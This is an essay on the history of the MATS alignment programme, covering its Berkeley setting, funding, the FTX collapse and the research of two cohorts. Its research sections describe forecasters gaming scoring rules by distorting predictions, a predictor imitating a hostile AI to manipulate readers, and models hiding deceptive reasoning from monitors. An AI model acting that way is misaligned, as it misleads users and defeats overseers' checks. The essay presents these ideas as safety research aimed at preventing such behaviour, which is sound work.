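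MATS chose to publish these accounts, and both men went on to found organisations. The accounts also do not separate the effect of living in Berkeley from that of having a mentor. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, by another former scholar, is more mixed. It calls SERI MATS "a great place to be", but describes most of that year as "flailing around unsure of what to do" and making mistakes.

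### The drawbacks of Berkeley

Kidd accepts that the Bay Area is very expensive and that not everyone can afford to move there. Stipends and free housing solved much of this problem for scholars, but they did not help people who could not leave a job or family for two months. Jacob Haimes, the host of Into AI Safety, lives in Colorado and asked whether people who could not or did not want to move were out of luck. Kidd replied that they could visit for about three months, take much of the benefit home and start a local group. He also recommended remote programmes, but thought they could not offer the same contacts unless senior researchers spent a lot of time on them.

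Moving did not guarantee a career either. Kidd recalled that in the summer of 2022 everyone seemed to come to the Bay Area, but "very few people got jobs". If researchers share their real views only in private, as his point about unpublished knowledge suggests, newcomers have a good reason to move to Berkeley, but people elsewhere cannot check whether those views are right.

Other critics worried about Berkeley's effect on people's thinking. In October 2022, Habryka wrote that many alignment researchers he had spoken to found it hard to think clearly in the social environment there. Many said they had better ideas after leaving or keeping their distance, although he did not know whether their work had improved. He had also felt strong pressure to keep interesting but socially awkward people out of the Lightcone office. He gave in, and later thought this was probably a terrible mistake.

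One office user told Pace that it was often hard to tell whether newcomers were interested in some research or trying to work out what would earn them rewards, because they asked much the same questions in both cases. These complaints were about the wider community, not MATS scholars in particular. But scholars may have felt the pressure more than most, because they were new and needed references and grants from established people.

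A researcher who had worked in the office since soon after it opened advised anyone setting up a successor to look for people who want to understand how agents work, instead of people who want to reduce the risk from AI. The researcher associated the first group with curiosity. MATS looked for motivation to work on alignment, so it selected partly for the desire to reduce risk, which this researcher thought less useful.

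Pace objected to the two-and-a-half-month format because he thought it had led Lightcone to invest too much in too many people. He would have preferred to get to know scholars at a four-day workshop and then invest further in a smaller number of the best. This would have been far cheaper, but it would also have favoured people who make a good impression quickly. The organisers, by contrast, had said in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* that even two months was sometimes too short to identify a truly promising researcher.

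### Scholar Support

Mentors taught scholars and also had a say in which of them got extensions. This gave scholars a reason to hide problems, such as two weeks wasted on a mistake or a loss of interest in the project, from their mentors, who were best placed to help.

Kidd (2022) discussed this kind of problem in *Air-gapping evaluation and support* on 26 December, eight days before the winter scholars were due to start in Berkeley. Evaluators, such as examiners, employers and grantmakers, look for flaws and want all the relevant information. Supporters, such as counsellors, need people to reveal the same flaws so that they can help. People who think a supporter will tell an evaluator may not ask for help.

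An evaluator could promise not to penalise anyone for being honest, but Kidd thought such a promise would be hard to enforce convincingly. Evaluators who also try to help may worry that they are making exceptions for some people but not others. Kidd's answer was to assign evaluation and support to different people and limit what they tell each other. He called this an air gap, the computer security term for keeping a machine physically disconnected from a network. Supporters would keep what they heard confidential unless someone might come to harm.

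*Air-gapping evaluation and support* mentions the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism as an example of a confidential role. The team deals with personal problems and complaints among effective altruists. A reader replied that it was not air-gapped. It is hard to keep support and evaluation separate in a small community, because the same people often help a newcomer, assess their work and know their friends.

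MATS introduced Scholar Support that winter. Its staff met scholars one-to-one to plan their research and deal with whatever was holding it up. For example, a scholar who had not understood a mentor's suggestion could work through it with staff before the next meeting. In the call for applications, Kidd and colleagues had promised only technical staff who would act as teaching assistants and might help with mentoring.

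This gave scholars somewhere safer to take a problem, but they still had to trust people who worked for the programme. It could also leave mentors so badly informed that one who did not know a scholar had been ill might conclude that the scholar was slow.

The first figures on the value of Scholar Support come from summer 2023. MATS reported that scholars who used it at least once met its staff for 3.4 hours on average. On average, scholars estimated that it had saved or added 22 productive hours over the summer, and valued it at $3,705. The median valuation was only $750, so a few scholars must have valued it far more than most did. The hours gained and the valuations were the scholars' own guesses, and they are weak evidence of whether confidentiality made the difference.

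MATS then added research management to the job. Its research managers now meet most scholars and mentors weekly and work with mentors to track scholars' progress. This lets them spot a failing project earlier, but it presumably weakens the separation Kidd wanted.

Kidd also credits MATS's survival partly to having a human resources department and a policy on community health, which some similar projects considered too restrictive. Such rules matter more when people live and work together, and when some can influence others' careers.

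### The Scholar Research Plan

The organisers also wanted scholars to think for themselves about why their projects mattered. One month into the Berkeley phase, each scholar had to submit a Scholar Research Plan containing a threat model describing how AI might cause a catastrophe, a theory of change explaining how the project would help prevent it, and a plan of action with outputs and deadlines. A scholar working with Hubinger might choose deceptive alignment as the threat, explain how developers could use a test for it, and promise a first experiment by a certain date.

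The plan fitted the organisers' view that researchers need broad knowledge of the field, the skill to pursue one question in depth, and the ability to work backwards from a possible disaster to something useful to do now. A scholar without this last ability could complete a mentor's project competently but never ask whether it would help.

By the end of the first month, scholars had enough experience of their topic to write a realistic plan, but in an eight-week programme that left only about four weeks to act on any criticism. This was very late to start again if the plan showed that the project was pointless.

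The requirement probably began in winter 2022–23. Neither 2022 announcement mentions it, but by early May 2023, before the next cohort had started, the organisers described it as an existing requirement. It later became a more formal assignment. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that former scholars graded the plans and that the median mark was 76 out of 100.

### Extensions in Berkeley and London

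In April 2022, Kidd and colleagues offered to keep funding promising scholars after the summer, at their mentors' discretion. For the winter cohort, they planned two-month extensions in Berkeley or London. By May 2023, they were describing a four-month extension programme, which gave scholars more time to finish their work and mentors more time to judge it.

Visas help to explain the choice of London. Scholars from some countries could enter the United States on a visa waiver, which allows stays of up to 90 days. Someone who arrived on 3 January had only 37 days left after 24 February, too few for a two-month extension. A scholar with a B-1 visa could stay for up to 180 days, just enough for the eight weeks and four more months.

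Conjecture, an alignment company in London, provided the office space and helped run the extension there. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022) records a grant of $457,380 in October 2022 for a cohort that had started in Berkeley. The date suggests this was the summer cohort. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) records another $245,000 in April 2023 for the winter cohort's extension.

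Some scholars found their own funding. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes grants to individuals and small projects that aim to improve the very long-run future. *April 2023*, by the fund's managers Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), lists at least seven grants to people continuing their work after SERI MATS, worth about $461,000 in total. (The Zhang cited here is Linchuan Zhang, not the programme's co-founder.) Quentin Feuillade-Montixi received $32,000 for a four-month extension in London, and Matt MacDermott received $24,000 for three months of work on agent foundations. Both grants come to $8,000 a month, the same as the Berkeley stipend.

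The largest of the seven, $167,480, went to a team of four who had begun their project during the programme. Larsen, by then a guest manager at the fund, assessed their application. He doubted their direction would lead to a full solution to alignment, and noted that none of them had an established research record. A strong reference from Wentworth, who had mentored Larsen the previous summer, helped persuade him. Larsen knew the field well enough to judge the proposal, but the case also shows how much a scholar could gain from being known to a few people.

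### What the programme cost

The table lists the grants for the three cohorts. The two largest were awarded in November 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars* (2022) and *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* (2022). Good Ventures is the foundation that funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, and AI Safety Support is a charity that helps people enter the field.

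| Date | Purpose | Funder and recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Pilot | Open Philanthropy to BERI | $195,000 |
| February 2022 | Mentorship programme with Hubinger | LTFF to Oliver Zhang | $3,600 |
| April 2022 | Summer 2022 cohort | Open Philanthropy to BERI | $1,008,127 |
| June 2022 | Summer 2022 cohort | LTFF to Victor Warlop | $316,000 |
| June 2022 | Managing the pilot and summer cohort | LTFF to Victor Warlop | $27,000 |
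| October 2022 | London extension, probably for the summer cohort | Open Philanthropy to Conjecture | $457,380 |
| November 2022 | Winter 2022–23 cohort | Open Philanthropy to BERI | $2,047,268 |
| November 2022 | Winter 2022–23 cohort | Open Philanthropy to AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 |
| April 2023 | London extension for the winter cohort | Open Philanthropy to Conjecture | $245,000 |

Open Philanthropy's grant for the summer cohort comes to about $32,500 for each of the 31 scholars. The programme offered each scholar a stipend of $6,000 for the online stage and $16,000 for Berkeley. If all 31 received both, the stipends cost $682,000, or about two thirds of the grant. That would leave about $10,500 per scholar for housing, travel, offices, events and staff.

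The LTFF's $316,000 makes this more plausible. With both grants, the programme had about $42,700 per scholar, and about half of that went on stipends. The figure still assumes that the organisers spent all the money on those 31 people and paid nothing to anyone who finished the online stage but did not go to Berkeley. Five such people would have cost another $30,000. The figure also omits the management grant, the London extension and Lightcone's free work.

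Open Philanthropy's two awards for the winter cohort, to BERI and AI Safety Support, total $3,585,268, or about $61,800 for each of the 58 scholars. Stipends at the same rates would have cost $1,276,000, a little over a third of the total. Kidd and colleagues had said that the LTFF would pay the stipends because SERI could not provide funding. But the fund's managers list no grant for the winter cohort as a whole around that time, so Open Philanthropy may have paid the stipends instead.

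The winter cohort looks much more expensive than the summer one, but some of its money may have paid for extensions or preparation for later cohorts. The gap is smaller if the London grants are included for both, at about $57,500 per scholar in the summer and $66,000 in the winter. The new Scholar Support staff probably account for part of the remaining difference.

Scholars received $16,000 for eight 40-hour weeks, or $50 an hour. The winter training paid between $50 and $100 an hour, depending on how many hours a scholar worked within the expected range of 60 to 120. The grants were deliberately below industry pay, but the organisers later said they were substantially higher than comparable academic salaries.

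Caleb Parikh, who wrote up the LTFF's $316,000 grant, thought the programme was vital because, like Kidd, he saw few other ways for junior researchers to get started. He was puzzled that more organisations did not run large internship programmes. He guessed that MATS looked after people better than most organisations would on a first attempt, often by providing housing and building a community. But a MATS scholar, unlike an intern, had no obvious path to a managed job at the same organisation.

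Parikh named seven mentors for the summer cohort: the six in the April announcement and Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC. Xu is therefore more likely than William Saunders to be the seventh mentor in MATS's count. Saunders may have started mentoring later in the year.

About 94% of the money in the table came from Open Philanthropy. The LTFF also depended partly on Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF and originally evaluated its grant to MATS, worked at Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy had stopped funding MATS, the organisers would have struggled to replace the money.

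### The collapse of FTX

The winter cohort's online training began on 7 November 2022. Four days later, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest donors to effective altruist causes, and its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had funded many AI safety projects.

Kidd says that MATS never took FTX funding. This spared it a sudden budget gap, and Open Philanthropy made its large awards for the winter cohort that same month. FTX's creditors also had no reason to ask MATS for money back. The people handling the bankruptcy later investigated $6.5 million that FTX had paid to another AI safety group.

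The scholars were more exposed. When Kidd and colleagues opened winter applications, they told applicants who wanted to work independently after the programme that they could apply to the LTFF or the FTX Future Fund. The Future Fund was gone before the scholars had finished their first week of training.

LTFF grants also became harder to get. With less funding available for such work, the fund's managers raised their standards at the end of 2022. They estimated that 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would not have met the new standard. Applications rose from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. By July the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and its managers had put on hold roughly 40% of the grants that met their standard.

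Kidd remembers that in the summer of 2022 "everyone was getting their projects funded", and thinks MATS is one of the few field-building projects from that period to have survived. The summer scholars finished in September, while that money was still available, but by the time the winter scholars finished in February, more people were competing for less money.

FTX's collapse also contributed to the closure of the Lightcone office, where they worked. Habryka had already begun to doubt whether the effective altruism and alignment communities were doing more good than harm, and he wrote that the collapse had greatly increased his doubts. One of his main reasons for closing the office was that he no longer wanted to help those communities grow so indiscriminately.

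## Research from the summer 2022 cohort

The summer scholars mostly wrote arguments, explanations and mathematics, and ran few experiments. Their best-known work includes a long paper on using language models safely as predictors, theorems about predictions that affect the predicted outcome, a survey of alignment research and an overview of shard theory.

### Which work came from this cohort?

The programme's cohort pages are unreliable. The summer 2022 page lists only two papers, one of which is *A Toy Model of Universality*, co-written by Neel Nanda, who was not a mentor until the winter. The winter 2022–23 page lists the theorems and dates them to August 2026, more than three years after they appeared.

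According to the acknowledgements in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson did most of their work on the theorems while in SERI MATS, with Hubinger mentoring both and Leo Gao also mentoring Hudson. Gao was listed as a mentor for the summer but not for the winter, so the work almost certainly began in the summer.

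The paper on predictors, *Conditioning Predictive Models*, does not credit the programme. It lists Hubinger, Adam Jermyn, Treutlein, Hudson and Kate Woolverton as authors, in order of contribution. It is only partly the cohort's work, though it grew in part out of posts that scholars wrote in July. The survey and the shard theory overview are easier to attribute to the programme, because Thomas Larsen and David Udell each credited SERI MATS and John Wentworth in their posts.

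### Using a language model as a predictor

Hubinger and colleagues asked what people could safely do with a very capable language model that only makes predictions. They compared it to a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show. A language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training text, including writing, publication on a website, and collection and filtering by a developer. To predict such text well, a model needs some picture of the world that produced it.

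A user gives the model some text to continue. According to the authors, the model infers which circumstances most probably led to that text, then predicts what else people would write in those circumstances. They call this conditioning. If the text describes a researcher starting a project and then introduces a report from a year later, the model has to infer what the researcher did in between.

The user can specify only what the cameras would record, and the model may infer an unexpected cause. For example, given text saying that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family. If the model also had the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might instead infer that there was an earthquake.

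The aim was to use this method to get help with alignment research. GPT-3.5 wrote that there was no single solution when given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", but started to describe one when the same title was presented as a technical report from ARC. The second answer at least looked like a more serious attempt, but the model may just have predicted that a report from ARC would claim more.

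To get useful work, the user has to describe circumstances in which someone would probably produce it. A title alone could also introduce an April Fools' joke, so the paper suggested adding evidence that the work is serious, such as a date, a web address and reviews by known researchers. It also recommended having the model predict what people would write without AI, because a prediction of what an AI would write could be dangerous.

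### How asking for good work could go wrong

As AI improves, a model prompted for exceptional research will increasingly predict that the author is an AI. A similar shift has already happened in chess, where the players of an exceptionally strong game were most likely people in 1990 and almost certainly computers by 2022. GPT-3.5 showed an early sign of predicting AI authorship when it ended an essay on the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer".

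If the model predicts that the most likely author is a hostile AI, it will imitate what that AI would write, which could include text designed to manipulate the reader. This is risky even if the model is neither hostile nor very intelligent, because even an imperfect imitation of a hostile superintelligence would be a bad source of advice.

As an invented example, suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to people solving alignment this year, and 1 in 10,000 to there already being a hostile superintelligence that would publish a false solution. If a user asks the model to continue a text announcing a solution, it will assign ten times as much probability to the false solution as to a real one. Asking for something people are very unlikely to produce is therefore unsafe, even if the model could produce it.

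One remedy is to describe a world where AI progress has stopped, perhaps because a nuclear war destroyed the industry but some safety researchers survived. A hostile AI could fake the evidence for this too, so the description must not be too improbable. Another remedy is to divide a problem into small parts and ask about each separately. The user could not feed each answer into the next question, because a year's research appearing overnight would suggest that an AI had written it. Asking many questions also adds risk. If each has an independent 1% chance of producing a hostile answer, the user should expect about one hostile answer per 100 questions.

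The authors also worried about self-fulfilling predictions, as Treutlein had in July. They noted that a model that acted to make the world more predictable might harm people, because living people are harder to predict than dead ones. They doubted that Armstrong's remedy of sometimes ignoring the prediction would be enough, because other AI systems might anticipate the prediction and act on it.

Their third major worry, which they called anthropic capture, was that the model might assign some probability to its training text having come from a simulation. A future AI could run many copies of the model's situation and change what happens in them to influence the model's predictions. Adding detail to a prompt would not help, because a simulation could include the same detail. They hoped that a model could learn a fixed representation of its cameras as physical objects in the real world, but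 thought developers would need interpretability tools to check.

Even if all this worked, the method would be safe only for tasks that people could do. The paper set the limit at what a group of highly capable people could achieve in perfect conditions over, say, five years. Its authors hoped this would be enough to help align the more powerful systems that came next.

### What became of the proposal

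The proposal assumes that language models infer the hidden causes of the text they process. One critic thought this a very strong assumption and did not expect a model to do anything so close to textbook probabilistic reasoning.

Later work gives the assumption some support. Shai (2024), in *Building the science of predictive systems for AI safety*, studied transformers, the kind of network used in language models. He used a mathematical theory of how an ideal predictor updates its beliefs about the hidden state of the process generating its data. He found that the networks' internal activity had the geometric pattern the theory predicted, even when that pattern was a fractal. The activity contained information about the whole future of the sequence, not just the next item.

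Shai's result shows that training a network to predict the next item can lead it to track hidden causes. But researchers can derive the expected pattern only if they have a description of how the data is generated, and nobody has one for the internet. The result also doesn't establish whether a large language model would represent its cameras as physical things, or how much weight it would give to the possibility of a hostile author.

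The proposal also depends on how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text. Hubinger and colleagues thought this further training might only select which circumstances the model predicts. Their methods would still apply in that case, but not if the training turned the model into something other than a predictor. They had wanted to avoid turning the model into an agent, but developers have since made much greater use of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train models that act as agents.

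No major developer seems to have restricted its models to predicting what people would do without AI. The proposal has largely been abandoned as a plan for building safe AI. The analysis of its hazards is still useful to anyone who asks a model to imitate an expert, particularly now that AI writes much more of the text online.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Treutlein and Hudson studied self-fulfilling predictions mathematically with Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper. They considered a forecaster, either a person or an AI, who wants the best score. A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome gets the best expected score only by being honest. Examples include squared error and the measure developers use to train language models to predict text. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*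 (2025) cites a 1956 paper on scoring rules that had already stated the assumption that the forecaster cannot affect the outcome.

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability p that a concert will sell out, and fans hurry to buy tickets if the forecast is high. The true probability is then

q = 0.2 + 0.6p.

A report of 0 leads to a true probability of 0.2, and a report of 1 leads to 0.8. The only accurate report is 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

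The expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures how far the report p is from the true probability q, and the second measures how uncertain the outcome is.

| Report | True probability | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

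The forecaster does best by reporting 0 or 1. Either report is wrong by 20 percentage points, but it also makes the outcome more predictable, which more than makes up for the inaccuracy. Substituting for q gives an expected error of 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, the only accurate report.

A forecaster can also gain from an inaccurate report when the forecast has a weaker influence on the outcome. If each extra point in the forecast raises the true probability by 0.3 points, and the accurate report is 0.6, the forecaster scores best by reporting 0.675, which makes the true probability about 0.62. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes makes an inaccurate report the best one, even when only one report is accurate and the true probability moves less than the forecast does. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes,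 an accurate report strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of also being the best one.

They also put a limit on how large the error can be. For squared error and two outcomes, the best report differs from the true probability by at most half the strength of the influence. In the concert example, the limit is 30 points and the actual error is 20. In 948 randomly generated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the report and the true probabilities was 0.10. This figure is only a rough guide, because the simulations deliberately used a simple model of how forecasts affect outcomes.

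### Two outcomes and three

With two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. To see how, let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p, and let f(p) be the true probability after a report of p. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

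p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p).

The left side is the error. On the right, f′ is the strength of the influence, G′ is how much the forecaster gains from making the event more likely, and G″ is how sharply the rule penalises a false report. The designer therefore needs a rule whose penalty is always large compared with the gain.

An exponential rule, G(p) = e^(Kp), does this because G′/G″ is always 1/K. With K = 60, the error in the concert example falls to 0.6/60, or one percentage point. The forecaster reports 0.525 when the true probability is 0.515.

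However, this rule penalises the same mistake about 22,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is a half. An AI trained with it might learn to predict well near two thirds and badly near a half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with this kind of guarantee has a similar defect, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

The exponential rule above can also favour a bad outcome. In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers' reactions would make a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% accurate. The rule would reward a forecast near 90%, which would probably cause the run. Reversing the rule would favour 10%, but the designer would have to know in advance which outcome was better.

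Even this imperfect solution fails with three outcomes, where the forecaster can shift probability in more than one direction. No proper scoring rule can then keep the error arbitrarily small for every possible response. When the influence is weak, the smallest error a designer can guarantee is at least proportional to its strength. Many practical questions have more than two possible answers, so this severely limits what a better scoring rule can achieve.

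The paper's alternative was to change how the forecaster learns. At each step, the forecaster treats the latest true probability as fixed and reports it, ignoring how the new report will change that probability. In the concert example, a forecaster who starts at 0 would report 0.2, then 0.32, then 0.392, gradually approaching 0.5. This removes the reward for manipulation, but if there are several accurate forecasts, the starting point can determine which one the process reaches. The training procedure therefore matters at least as much to AI developers as the score.

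Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation when there are two outcomes, and had proposed some rules that avoid it. He considered only particular ways a forecast might affect an outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues covered a much wider range of effects, derived limits on the error and proved the impossibility result for three outcomes.

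The 2025 paper examines forecasts conditional on some other fact. For example, a forecaster could give the probability of a sell-out for each possible number of fans who try to buy tickets. If the forecast affects sales only by changing that number, the correct probabilities do not depend on the forecast.

### Larsen and Lifland's survey

Larsen spent part of the summer finding out what other alignment researchers were doing. He wrote about 85% of *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022), and Eli Lifland wrote the rest and helped edit it. It took them about 75 hours.

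The survey opens with a table of 24 groups and approaches, giving the problem each works on, its method and its size. OpenAI, for example, had about 30 alignment researchers, while some approaches had only one or two people. The main text explains the reasoning behind each approach, then gives Larsen's opinion and sometimes Lifland's.

Several overviews already existed, including ones by Nanda, Hubinger and Critch. This one was useful to newcomers because it covered small projects as well as large companies, and separated descriptions from opinions. It appeared shortly before applications opened for the winter cohort, and covered the groups or agendas of most mentors applicants could choose.

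Newcomers also used Larsen's article outside MATS. One study group took it as the starting point for a session on Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Conjecture, according to the event page, *What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. The group planned to cover four more entries the following week. Larsen later covered the same subject in a podcast episode by Pour, *Technical alignment overview w/ Thomas Larsen*, which was billed as a quick way to learn about the field.

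Larsen and Lifland expected to make mistakes and hoped readers would correct them. Larsen updated the entry on DeepMind after a comment from Rohin Shah, who worked there, and rewrote the one on the Center for AI Safety after an employee responded. For another organisation, he copied a description that one of its board members had supplied. The corrections made the survey more reliable, but they also show how much a newcomer could get wrong after 75 hours. Larsen and Lifland said they knew little about most academic work and had included only a few academics.

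Larsen thought there was less than a 10% chance that Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory would connect with deep learning in time, but he assumed that human-level AI was probably about ten years away. Lifland thought 25 to 30 years was more likely. A reader who overlooked Larsen's assumption might dismiss a whole area of research for the wrong reason.

One entry in the survey describes a summer project that Tamera Lanham was then working on alone. She wanted language models to reason in plain English so that another system could check their reasoning for signs of deception. Larsen noted that a model might learn to hide its reasoning in innocent-looking text. He also reported an objection from Wentworth that an AI could wipe out humanity as a side effect of some other plan, without ever thinking about harming people. Monitoring models' written reasoning has since become a common safety measure.

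### Udell's overview of shard theory

Shard theory suggests that training produces many separate influences, called shards, each active in particular situations, whereas Hubinger worried about a system with one coherent goal. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Turner worked, credits the theory to Turner and Quintin Pope. In its example, a person finds it rewarding to see a friend smile. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, and over time the person comes to value friendship.

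Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) applied the same reasoning to AI systems that learn from rewards. He published the overview on 11 August, more than three weeks before the main essay by the theory's originators, Turner and Pope, both of whom he thanked for feedback. One reader liked the post but thought it went too fast for newcomers.

Udell concluded that a small mistake in a system's goal could be disastrous if it has only one, but that developers might partially succeed if it has many shards. Even if such a system cared about people only as one concern among many, it might preserve much of what they value.

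The main objection is that an intelligent system might change its own shards. People sometimes try to get rid of a craving for junk food because it conflicts with their other aims. An AI that could modify itself might remove unwanted shards much more thoroughly, and its concern for people might be among them. A defender of the theory replied that shards would protect themselves, and that people have kept many competing values instead of letting one take over. The human example is weak evidence about AI, because people have very little power to rewrite their own minds. The defender acknowledged that nobody knew what people would do if they had more of that power.

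Another reader questioned whether the theory explained anything its rivals could not. Udell had given the example of someone who turns down a place at a top law school for fear of becoming more selfish. In shard theory, the person's other values act to stop the selfish one from growing stronger. But a person with a single, unified set of goals would also have a reason to avoid a school that might change them.

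Udell identified evidence that could count against the theory. People seem to get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older, sometimes just by thinking about them long afterwards. This is hard to explain if only rewards and punishments can change the strength of a shard. He thought difficulties like this might even prove the theory false.

LessWrong's *Shard Theory* index lists Turner's plan for training an AI to value diamonds, published on 6 October 2022, and Nate Soares's criticism of it, published a week later. In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a scholar in the winter cohort argued that it was a mistake to ask whether shard theory was true, because it was a collection of related claims that people should judge separately. This was sensible, since the theory's terms were still vague. Turner later tested one of the theory's claims on a maze-solving network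 and found that the network had several goals that depended on its situation.

### New ideas and explanations

Oesterheld and colleagues' theorems were the summer's clearest new results. They depend only on their stated assumptions, so they have not gone out of date as AI systems have changed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* took much of its basic approach from earlier work, including that of Janus, McDonell and Reynolds. Its main contribution was to examine many possible remedies in one place and explain where each might fail.

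Larsen and Udell mostly explained other people's work, as the pilot's participants had done in their distillations. Wentworth, who mentored them both, considered this a research skill in its own right. The field was changing quickly, and parts of the survey were soon out of date. For example, the Future of Humanity Institute, one of its 24 entries, closed in 2024.

These are some of the cohort's most successful pieces, so they probably make its work look more finished than it was. The posts scholars published in July were generally more tentative, and few led to a paper.

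Ideas that people could test on real models attracted the most follow-up research. Udell later wrote a paper with Turner and others on steering language models by changing their internal activity. MATS lists that paper under the winter cohort and counts 475 citations for it, compared with 11 for the theorems on scoring rules.

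## Research from the winter 2022–23 cohort

The winter scholars' best-known projects are experiments on trained networks. One team looked for a goal inside a network that solves mazes, then changed what language models wrote by altering their internal activity. In another project, researchers searched language models for neurons that respond to French or computer code. Two projects from the same months, on strange tokens and networks that learn group theory, are harder to assign to a cohort.

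Alex Turner described Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and Monte MacDiarmid as his team for "MATS 3.0", the winter cohort. MATS also lists Wes Gurnee, who led the search for neurons, under that cohort, but it lists the other two projects under summer 2022. The summer date is probably wrong for the work on tokens, because *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) dates that work to January 2023, when the winter scholars were in Berkeley.

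The group theory project probably belongs to the earlier cohort. In the acknowledgements of *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), Bilal Chughtai thanks "SERI MATS 2.1". The ".1" probably marks an extension, since MATS says that Jesse Hoogland took part in 3.0 and 3.1. Chughtai was therefore most likely working between the two cohorts, with Neel Nanda as his supervisor.

### The maze-solving network

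Turner's team studied a network that other researchers had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened when the cheese was somewhere else. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Either behaviour would have earned the reward in training, so this is a small, harmless example of a system learning a goal its developers did not intend.

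The team examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Using three distances, they could predict with 82% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71% for always guessing that it would. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the team adjusted for walking distance. This is odd, because the network sees the whole maze at once and only the walking distance affects how soon the reward arrives.

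In the forum post that first reported the work, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), the team said they had predicted this from shard theory, since nearby cheese should activate a cheese-seeking shard. They had also expected the mouse to choose the cheese more often when the fork was near the corner, as it usually had been in training, but they found the opposite when they held the other distances constant.

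They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was, and the team found ten more like it by eye.

To test whether these eleven channels mainly carried the cheese's location, they replaced the channels' activations in one maze with those from another. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in different places. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, but also a little other information.

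The team could also redirect the mouse by editing activations by hand. When they set one of that layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to a high value, the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze. On mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the network then gave each step towards the chosen square a typical probability of 0.65. Editing all eleven channels raised this only to 0.70. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the team did not find.

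A cruder method proved more influential. The team ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and took the difference in activations as a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector on later moves, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese, but adding it had almost no effect.

Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector removed the signal that cheese was at a particular spot, while adding it only repeated a signal the network already had. If so, the vector should also work in other mazes with cheese in the same spot, and it did. This looks more like hiding the cheese from the mouse than weakening a drive to reach it, although the mouse did not always behave as if the cheese had gone. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about goals than the team implied when it spoke of modifying them.

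The maze study has had little direct follow-up, and MATS counts only 22 citations. It located a goal in the network but did not establish whether the network plans a route. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied that question using a box-pushing puzzle in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They found that their network learned to move in circles in complicated positions, which gave it extra steps of computation before committing to a course of action.

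### Activation addition

Turner wanted to know whether the same kind of subtraction would work on a language model. Early in the maze project, he estimated a 60% chance that this method could quickly change a model's values without further training. He lowered his estimate to 35% on 4 March 2023, after some other vectors had failed on the mouse, and raised it to 65% five days later.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, called the method activation addition. They choose two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", run the model on each and record the activations at one layer. When the model later processes a user's text, they add the difference at that layer:

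h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Here h is the activation produced by the user's text, h₊ and h₋ are those produced by the two prompts, and c sets the strength of the change. GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI model they used most, has 1,600 of these values for each token. For one of them, if "Love" gives 5, "Hate" gives 1 and the user's text gives 3, then with c = 2 the new value is 3 + 2 × (5 − 1) = 11. The model continues its computation with the new value, and its weights stay the same.

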